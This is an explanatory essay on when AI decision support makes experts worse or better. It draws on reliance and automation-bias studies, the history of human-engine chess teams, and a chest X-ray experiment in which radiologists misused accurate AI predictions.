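# When AI assistance makes expert work worse, and when it starts to help

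## What it means for AI help to make an expert worse

AI decision support is software that gives a skilled person a prediction, a warning or a draft and leaves the final decision to them. A radiologist reads a scan with a program's estimate beside it. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggested block of code. A doctor describes a case to a chatbot before settling on a diagnosis. According to *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Wharton Human AI Research's summary of a discussion among business-school researchers, much AI deployment now rests on the belief that a person and an AI together will outperform either one alone. Experiments support this belief for some kinds of work, but in other kinds experts have done worse with AI than without it.

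An expert can ignore an AI's advice, but she can still do worse with it than without it if she uses it badly. In decision theory, more information never lowers the expected quality of a decision made by someone who weighs evidence perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts from that result and examines when it no longer holds. The paper's perfect reasoner knows how reliable the AI is, how reliable her own judgment is, and how far the two draw on the same evidence. Real experts seldom know any of this. In the model, the effect of assistance equals the value of the new information in the AI's output minus the loss from using that output badly. When the loss is larger, the expert would have done better without the AI.

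AI advice can also do harm when the expert makes no mistake in reasoning. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who sees AI advice and then chooses how much further checking to do, where checking takes effort. In one example, she must decide whether to treat a patient who may have any of three conditions. Treatment helps a great deal in one, helps a little in another and does harm in the third. Without the AI, she would gather diagnostic information before acting. The advice can leave her sure enough to skip that step, and her treatment decisions then get worse on average. The effort she saves may make this worthwhile for her, but it doesn't help the patient. This can happen with three possible states of the world, as in the example, but Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot happen with only two.

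### Three measurements and what they can show

To find out whether an AI makes experts worse, a study needs scores from three conditions on comparable cases. The *unaided expert* does the task without AI. The *AI alone* gives an answer that no human can change. The *assisted expert* sees or uses the AI's output and makes the final decision.

AI assistance causes *impairment* when an expert does worse with it than without it, and *augmentation* when the expert does better. *Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, is a stricter standard that requires the expert and the AI together to do better than either does alone.

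In an invented case, an expert working alone is right 80% of the time and an AI working alone is right 85%. Researchers then measure the expert's accuracy with the AI's help on three occasions.

| Assisted expert | Against the unaided expert (80%) | Against the AI alone (85%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2 points worse | 7 points worse | Impairment |
| 82% | 2 points better | 3 points worse | Augmentation without complementarity |
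| 88% | 8 points better | 3 points better | Complementarity |

There is little to dispute about 78% or 88%, but accounts of the same experiment can disagree about 82% even when they all have the numbers right. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after buying the software sees 20 fewer errors per thousand cases and calls the purchase a success. Someone who compares the doctors using the software with the software alone sees 30 more errors per thousand and calls the doctors' involvement harmful.

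The right comparison depends on the alternatives. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that augmentation, where the pair outperforms the human alone, is a sensible target when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the AI could do the job alone, the pair has to outperform the AI to be worth keeping on performance grounds.

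Vaccaro and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the outcome changed with the task, while the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. The participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% alone, so the result was augmentation but not complementarity. When they had to classify images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that again scored 73% alone, which is complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. This hypothesis is directly relevant to experts, though two tasks are not enough to settle it.

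Most studies don't measure how well the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 came with a score for the AI alone. The usual finding is that assisted people beat unaided people but don't beat the better of human and AI. There is therefore far more evidence for the first part of that finding than for the second. Studies behind headlines about AI helping professionals have often measured only augmentation, the improvement over unaided work, so they couldn't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

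### Two crossovers, and three meanings of "before"

The AI in the invented case stayed at 85% throughout, but a real AI may improve from one version to the next. The *first crossover* is the level of AI capability above which assistance stops harming the expert and starts to help. The *second crossover* is the level above which the AI alone beats the assisted expert. If they come in that order, then between them the expert and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Above the second crossover, the expert may still gain from the AI, as she does at 82%, but her part in the decision lowers accuracy.

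The second crossover can come before the first. At 78%, the AI in the example makes the expert worse, but it already does better alone than she does with or without it. Amin and colleagues show that in their model, complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help the expert before it becomes good enough to replace her. Otherwise, the best choice switches directly from the expert alone to the AI alone. Some tasks may have no real first crossover, because even a weak AI helps.

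People often say of a new tool that things get worse before they get better, and with AI this can mean three separate things.

"Worse" can mean worse than the expert's work with a less capable AI. Chen and colleagues show that, in theory, even a rational user's decisions can get worse and then better as the AI's advice becomes more informative. To test this, researchers would give comparable experts weaker and stronger systems and hold everything else fixed.

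AI help can make an expert worse until the expert learns to use the tool. An expert who discovers over some months where the AI tends to fail may raise their score from 78% to 88%, even if the AI itself doesn't change. This learning also delays the second crossover, because an expert who uses the AI well remains useful for longer as the AI improves. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to detect this learning, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon will miss it.

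Or it can mean before anyone reorganises the work. An expert who is shown an AI's output still does the old job, with one more thing to read. Wharton Human AI Research reports that the economist Alex Moehring suggests organisations might automate decisions where the AI is highly confident and have experts focus on harder cases. This kind of *routing*, which sends each case to either the human or the AI, could raise accuracy without improving the model or giving the expert more training.

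The distinction matters in practice because waiting for a better model, training the staff and redesigning the workflow are different remedies. A rise from 78% to 88% while the AI stays at 85% is not evidence that a more capable AI would have helped.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*Overreliance* means accepting wrong AI advice. A driver who knows the way home overrelies on the satnav when she follows it down a road she knows is closed. *Underreliance* means rejecting or discounting correct AI advice. The same driver underrelies on the satnav when it shows a real traffic jam and she takes her usual route into it.

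Suppose the expert and the AI in the invented example answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree and are right on 700, agree and are wrong on 50, and disagree on 250. The AI is right on 150 of the disagreements and the expert on the other 100, so the AI scores 85% overall and the expert 80%. If the expert keeps her answer wherever the two agree, her assisted score depends only on how she answers the 250 questions where they disagree.

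Suppose she takes the AI's answer in 60 of the 150 cases where only the AI was right, and in 40 of the 100 where only she was right. She gains 60 correct answers and loses 40, which brings her to 82%. She still finishes 30 cases behind the AI, because she beats it in the 60 cases where she rightly kept her own answer but loses to it in the 90 where she rejected a correction. In this set-up, an expert can fall below her unaided score only by accepting wrong advice, and below the AI's score only by rejecting right advice. Choosing correctly every time would bring her to 95%.

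Researchers count reliance in much the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases into four outcomes, based on whether the person was right or wrong at first and whether they switched when the AI disagreed. In the experiment behind *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 assisted assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off 67 times. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right first answer with a wrong one, so at that cut-off the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected. The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of all the assessments, but the share must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong.

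Underreliance can be more common than overreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. The two errors also reinforce each other. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the rate of underreliance rose to 64.5%.

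Such figures may not hold for experts at work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Twenty tested novices, and twenty used a sequence of steps, typically with participants giving an answer before seeing the AI's. In many jobs, the AI's output is on the screen from the start, so the expert may never form her own view for it to change.

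*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, is one explanation for overreliance in a particular case. For example, a writer who sees no red line under a sentence may not reread it. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported on a study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's error-marking switched on. Students with high verbal test scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores went from 12.3 to 17. The better proofreaders therefore lost nearly all of their advantage. The letter included mistakes that Word missed and correct phrases that it flagged, so an ordinary letter would not have shown so large a loss.

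In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two forms of the bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. She had 80 students, none of them pilots, perform simulated flight tasks, some with a monitoring aid and some without. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always accurate.

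Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and students without it averaged 83.68. This is augmentation, and it put the aided students about level with the aid itself, which was right on 88. But on the six events that the aid missed, students without it caught 97% and students with it caught 65%. The aided students also followed an average of almost four of the aid's six wrong instructions. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) also found, in a simulated air traffic control task, that people were more accurate than in a manual condition when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

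So an average can hide an impairment, and the impairment may be in the task the human was there to do. It is also hard to fix. In a follow-up, Skitka found that neither adding a second crew member nor ordering people to verify every instruction reduced either kind of error. Teaching people about the bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. People can learn to question an alert, but to notice when one is missing they have to watch everything, which is the work the aid was meant to take over.

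### Speed, accuracy and quality

The scores so far count right answers, but expert work also takes time, and much of it has no single right answer. AI can improve one of accuracy, speed and quality while making another worse. Reading and checking its output takes extra time. In a trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, doctors using the language model GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer. Skipping the checks saves time but reduces accuracy. AI may also make a report clearer and more polished even though its main recommendation is wrong.

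Complementarity, as researchers usually define it, ignores most of this. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the standard test is pass-or-fail. A human-AI pair passes if it makes less error than the better of its two members alone, regardless of the margin or the time taken. Two poor performers can pass by doing slightly better together. If a doctor gains one percentage point of accuracy by using an AI but takes twice as long per patient, the pair still passes as long as the AI alone is less accurate than the pair, even though the doctor may see half as many patients.

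## Chess: human and computer teams from 1998 to 2026

Chess avoids some of these measurement problems. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and time spent checking a computer's advice counts against the player, who loses if the clock runs out. Chess players have also worked for decades with machines that can beat them. There is decent evidence that a human with a computer was for some years stronger than a computer alone. The usual story adds that the human then became useless, but there is less evidence for this than most people who repeat it seem to realise.

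### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. The next year he introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player consults a computer during the game and then decides on the move. In the first match, at León in Spain, he and Veselin Topalov had an hour each per game and the same software, and they drew 3–3. León held more of these events until 2002. Both players had a computer's help, so the results couldn't show whether an assisted player would do better or worse than the computer alone.

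*Freestyle chess* dropped the restrictions and let players form teams, use any number of programs and computers, and take advice from anyone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, the PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008. Players call a human-computer team a *centaur* and a chess program an *engine*. Entrants could also let an engine play by itself, so centaurs sometimes played against engines that had no human help.

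The favourites in the first PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament, in June 2005, included two Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware. Both were eliminated before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. One machine running without human help reached the quarter-finals, but a grandmaster with a weaker computer then outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

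The winner was an unknown team called ZackS. After the final, its members turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Without computers, players at that level have practically no chance against a grandmaster. Using three ordinary PCs, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Dobrov had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Many spectators had suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping ZackS, which he denied.

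An engine alone could still do well. In the sixth tournament, in 2007, the engine Rybka ran on 32 processors without human help and came first in the qualifying stage, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* by Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who later directed freestyle events. In the final, the same machine came sixth, and a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

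### How two amateurs beat grandmasters

Stephen and Cramton described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and a database of past games. To choose a move, they first listed candidates, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience of similar positions or from moves the engines agreed on. They then divided the analysis, each taking a few lines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the two engines' evaluations of it.

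This helps because an engine can only calculate so far ahead. If the decisive event lies just beyond that point, the engine misjudges the position. This is called the *horizon effect*. A human can get around it by playing a few moves down a promising line and restarting the search from there. Nobody has time to do this for every move, so the skill lies in choosing where to do it. When two engines disagree about a position, at least one is wrong, so that position is a good one to investigate.

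Preparation also mattered. In the game that decided the final, Stephen played an opening he had tested in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16, he used an idea from a recent correspondence game instead of the quiet retreat given in the opening books. By then, the seconds added for each move had left ZackS with more time than at the start, while Dobrov had already used several minutes. Later, nearly all their engines ranked a small pawn move first. The two amateurs played a queen move instead, because they thought Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to carry out his only sensible plan. They won, although that doesn't prove the engines' move was worse.

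None of these jobs requires a grandmaster's strength. By 2005 every serious entrant had software that could calculate tactics, so a grandmaster's own calculation mattered much less than usual, and less than knowing that a particular engine misjudged certain positions. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) includes a remark that chess masters had fared less well in the early years of freestyle because they knew little about computers.

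However, the result is weaker evidence for process over strength than its fame suggests. ZackS won the four-game final with one win and three draws. Against another opponent, they couldn't resolve a complicated position in the time they had and nearly lost. In the next game they argued about a promising position and missed the best move. Their victory does show that computer assistance helped them enormously, since two club players could never have reached that level unaided. But both teams in the final had assistance, so the result doesn't show how ZackS would have done against Shredder or Fritz running alone on the same computers.

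### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess statistics, tried to compare freestyle teams with computers alone directly from the moves they played. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) used 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves by one entrant. The data included games from the freestyle tournaments, correspondence championships and games between engines. A more recent engine, Stockfish 4, evaluated the moves in every game.

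Regan measured quality in three ways. The first was how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish. The second was the average error, the value each move gave up by Stockfish's estimate. The third was the same error scaled to the state of the game, because players give up more when one side is already clearly ahead. Regan left out positions where either side led by more than three pawns.

He compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with almost as many by engines alone. Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 for agreement with Stockfish. They took slightly under half of the top places on both measures of error. The best engine results on error came from matches run by an engine-testing group with longer time limits than the freestyle events, so some of those engines had more time per game than the freestyle teams did.

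It is also hard to use an engine to measure whether humans improve on engines, because Stockfish may score a team's move as a mistake when it is better than Stockfish's own choice. In an earlier version of the study, Regan evaluated the moves with Rybka 3. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results in their favour, so he repeated the work with Stockfish.

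Two problems remain with the new judge. A team that plays moves on which several engines agree will probably agree more often with another engine too, whether or not those moves are best. Humans also tend to steer games into positions with fewer reasonable options, even when they play with a computer, where it is easier to match the judge's choice. Regan's figures fit the view that centaurs were at least as good as engines in those years, but I would put little weight on the lead in move-matching by itself.

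### When nearly every game is a draw

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines throughout. If humans can still add anything to engine play, they should be able to do it with that much time. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with a score of +2, meaning two more wins than losses. Edwards (2023) admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, before strong engines existed, with +12.

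Edwards remembers when research could still beat the engines. In one of his games, a respected opening book recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead. Engines of the time also rated it highly, but the ending was a draw because Black could set up a blockade. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning ending, too many moves ahead for those engines to calculate. He thinks newer engines based on neural networks have fixed most of these weaknesses.

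Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the world final shows how hard it has become to win. Edwards planned to make Black push one pawn down the board, and he needed 37 moves to force it to the square he wanted. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

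The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all in draws, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), written for the International Correspondence Chess Federation. Games in which neither side can realistically win may finish first, so the remaining 46% could still produce a win. Despite the draws, entries for the preliminary stage of the championship rose by almost 23% in a year.

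Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn, so even a crude way of separating the players could matter. Organisers have looked for ways to do this. Some freestyle players proposed starting games from sharper openings. Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, devised a scoring system that grades draws, and a tournament of 13 strong correspondence players began testing it as a tiebreaker in November 2025. A win scores 5–0, and a draw scores 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 if neither does.

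Some readers disliked the idea. One objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar expects White to avoid lifeless openings, because an equal draw would count as a success for Black. Even if the system works, it will rank assisted players only against each other, so consistent differences between people with similar engines wouldn't show whether the best players were improving the engine's play or only weakening it less than others did.

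### Teams against engines playing alone

Draws between assisted players are a poor test of whether humans still contribute anything. Both sides have engines, and whatever the humans add may cancel out. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many players believe, even a better team can't win against an opponent who makes no serious mistake. Many people still take the draws as proof that humans add nothing, and The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, concludes that chess has reached the point where a human can only get in the engine's way.

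The economist Tyler Cowen expected the second crossover, when the human advantage disappears, to come earlier in fast chess than in slow chess. He noted in *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that humans had added nothing for some time in games of a minute or less. Some players thought the same had become true at ninety minutes a game, though not at a day per move.

The best direct test is probably the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants played each other at 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs (human and computer teams) led engines running alone 53.5–42.5 over 96 games, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Nickel's published figures can also be broken down by engine.

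| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Score for centaurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 27–21 |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 9–4 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5–2.5 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 15–15 |

The centaurs' whole lead came from games against Stockfish and Houdini. They broke even against Cryptic, a private engine on very powerful hardware. Chance could also explain the total of 24 wins to 13 losses, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten if wins and losses were equally likely. Centaurs also had the white pieces more often, but correcting for that would lower their score only from about 56% to 54%.

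Much of the centaurs' advantage seems to have come from preparation. They scored 20 of their 24 wins with White, and Nickel concludes that they mainly exploited opening advantages. An engine playing automatically tends to repeat itself, so an opponent can study its earlier games. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who finished second, prepared an opening for one such engine after another player had beaten it. The engines also had some human help, since people had prepared their opening books.

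Humans also lost points for their teams. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists games from the Freestyle Battle 2014 in which a player slipped with the mouse or entered the wrong move. In another game, a centaur missed a win because he trusted several engines that rated a promising queen check as no better than a draw. His opponent had noticed the move because a different engine, Komodo, was analysing it. A centaur team, Anson Williams and his helpers, still won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

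In a smaller match that July, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, using the 2008 engine Rybka 3, played four games against Stockfish 5 alone and lost 3.5–0.5. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) gives ratings of about 3050 for Rybka and 3290 for Stockfish. At those ratings, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games, so the result is almost no evidence of whether Naroditsky helped or hurt.

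His notes on the games are more useful because they describe him relying on Rybka both too much and too little. In the first game, he blindly followed Rybka's top suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing. Later in that game, after losing faith in Rybka, he rejected a correct suggestion. In the second game, he grew tired, quickly played a move that Rybka had only briefly preferred, and lost a likely draw. He got his one draw by choosing an opening against Rybka's advice and blocking the position, which Stockfish misjudged.

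By 2017 the difference between centaurs and engines had almost vanished. An engine called Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, posted under his playing name, Ozymandias, Molina calculated that after 20 rounds Zor had a performance rating of 2600 and the best three regular centaurs had ratings between 2587 and 2589. Zor had scored 11.5 points and the highest-rated of those centaurs 11. That half-point gap doesn't establish who was stronger, because they had faced different opponents and Molina had corrected some results and playing modes himself.

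The players' own view was milder than the claim that humans had become a burden. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, still agreed that a centaur (a human playing with an engine) plays better than an engine alone, but called the difference between the best centaurs and the best engines negligible. Another participant said that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or from games against weak entrants. Because so few games were decisive, a single mouse slip could outweigh anything a human's good judgment added.

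Nobody seems to have published a comparable test with the later neural-network engines. Such a test would match strong correspondence players using an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware, equal time and the same opening preparation. The two sides would have to play each starting position twice, once with each colour, from positions that don't lead straight to a draw. Otherwise, if nine games in ten were drawn, the match would need about 1,000 games to distinguish a true 51–49 advantage from luck, and a single correspondence game can last more than a year.

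## Radiologists given accurate AI predictions

In radiology, unlike in chess today, researchers can directly compare radiologists alone, AI alone, and radiologists using AI on the same scans. In one large experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their readings on average.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled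 it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone, while radiologists usually also know something about the patient, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both.

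Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each worked in all four conditions. One group of 159 read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient twice. The 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in every condition, in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so they had time to forget what the AI had predicted. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

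Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave it was above 50%.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest). Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone with unaided radiologists by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined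 a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction scored 0.88, so the reading and the prediction each contained some information that the other lacked.

The AI's lead depends on whose judgment counts as correct. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai panel's judgment with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the patient's history. Saying that the AI was at least as good as a typical participant is safer than saying it was clearly better.

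### An average that hid gains and losses

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but no closer to the panel's answer. A radiologist who gave a 70% probability to an opacity that the panel found had an error of 0.30. The average error was 0.226 when radiologists had only the X-ray. Adding the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, well within the margin of error, while adding the patient's history lowered it by 0.009, or about 4%. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer. On average, then, comparing assisted with unaided radiologists shows neither augmentation nor impairment.

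The benefit from history is small, and some of it may arise because the panel that set the standard had also read the history. When the standard was instead the average assessment of participants who had seen only the X-ray, history gave no benefit and the AI raised the error by 0.019. The panel is probably the better standard, since a patient's symptoms are real evidence. The experiment is stronger evidence that the AI brought no large benefit than that its average effect was exactly zero.

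The average also combines opposite effects. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better than those who didn't when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, but worse when it put the probability between about 20% and 60%. Few cases had probabilities above that range, so the results there are uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI helped when radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence, because a radiologist who gives a finding a 2% probability can hardly go lower. If she reads the same X-ray again, her second estimate will tend to be higher even without an AI. The results sorted by the AI's probability don't have this problem.

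Seeing uncertain AI predictions would not make a perfect reasoner do worse, so the radiologists must have been drawing the wrong conclusions from them.

### How two readings of 30% become 37%

Agarwal and colleagues considered two mistakes a radiologist might make. She may give the AI's reading too little weight compared with her own. She may also treat the two readings as independent, although both come from the same X-ray. This second mistake is called *correlation neglect*.

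To separate them, the researchers modelled how a radiologist's probability changes when she sees the AI's. The model uses odds, so that a probability of 30% becomes odds of 3 to 7:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

A perfect reasoner sets both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and counts only what the AI's reading adds to what she already knows. A radiologist who underweights the AI has a *b* smaller than her *d*. One who neglects the overlap counts the AI's evidence as if she had never seen the X-ray.

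Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain why radiologists did worse when the AI was uncertain. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes her decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too, so she can't end up worse off. But if she neglects the overlap, she can move too far, or even in the wrong direction.

The researchers fitted the model to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. The best-fitting version included both mistakes, with weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

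In an invented case that applies those weights, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an opacity at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow, and has detected nothing she missed, so she should stay at 30%.

However, only about 15% of the cases in the experiment had a finding of this kind, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence that the opacity is there. It raises the odds from 3:17 to 3:7, a factor of about 2.4. If the radiologist treats this as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she multiplies her own odds by 2.4 and arrives at 51%. With the weights from the experiment, she arrives at 37%.

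That can be enough to change the patient's care. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if missing a finding were about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending follow-up once the probability passes about 33%. She would therefore recommend follow-up at 37% but not at 30%, even though neither she nor the AI had put the probability above 30%.

Underweighting the AI limited the damage in this case, but it makes the radiologist's estimate worse when the AI adds new information. Suppose the AI gives the same patient 5%. At full weight, its evidence would lower her estimate from 30% to 11%, but with the weights from the experiment, her estimate falls only to 26%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore improve their use of the 5% but worsen their use of the 30%, unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

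Some of the evidence for this account comes from cases where neglecting the overlap should mislead a radiologist. In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way on its own and the opposite way once the model allowed for the radiologist's own reading. Seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error in those assessments by 0.042. In another 25.1%, where the theory predicts that even a radiologist who neglects the overlap should benefit, the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, where the theory makes no firm prediction, the error rose by 0.032. Together these changes almost cancel out, which is consistent with the flat average.

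The researchers did not preregister their method for choosing between the models. The method also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything she saw in the image that the AI could have seen too. The choice of model affects the explanation for the harm from uncertain predictions, but not the finding that they do harm.

### Sending each case to one reader

The same results show few cases that a radiologist and the AI should decide together. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its help, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI and did best without seeing its prediction.

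Agarwal and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if a hospital ran the AI first and used its probability to choose whether the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an AI-assisted radiologist should decide each case. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10, about what they had paid, and that the AI's was free.

The best choice depends on how much harm a missed finding does. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every case, the most accurate version of this routing reduced harm from wrong decisions and saved about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

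Moehring's suggestion of routing is based on this evidence, and it applies only as long as radiologists keep making the same mistakes. A perfect reasoner would benefit from seeing the AI's prediction in every uncertain case, so training that corrected both mistakes would restore the argument for having radiologists and AI work together.

Routing cases between the AI and radiologists also faces practical obstacles. The calculation deals with one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. If the AI's prediction is confident for the lungs but uncertain for the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, and much of the saving disappears. Routing fits more easily where doctors are looking for a single disease, as in mammography. Nobody in the experiment worked under such a system, and radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones with uncertain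 AI predictions.

### Who gained and who lost

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the same radiologists across 15 findings. They also compared each radiologist's assisted and unaided readings, measuring error on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3 points. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were large enough to change how a radiologist ranked among colleagues. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

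Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools predicted how AI assistance would affect a radiologist's performance. None of them did, either separately or together. When the researchers used all three to divide radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less, the two groups gained almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.09 points.

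The size of the AI's error mattered much more. Seeing the AI's probability reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the panel's, but increased them by about 17 points in the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off. Radiologists evidently had trouble telling good predictions from bad ones. This may be why experience didn't help, since years of reading X-rays don't teach a doctor where a particular program fails.

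Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between radiologists' skill without the AI and how much they improved with it, even though weaker readers have more mistakes to correct. They measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. A simpler analysis misleadingly suggests that weaker readers gain the most, because some radiologists look weak only because they were unlucky with their unaided cases. Their luck tends to return to normal when they read with the AI, which makes the AI seem to have helped them. Radiologists who were better without the AI generally remained better with it.

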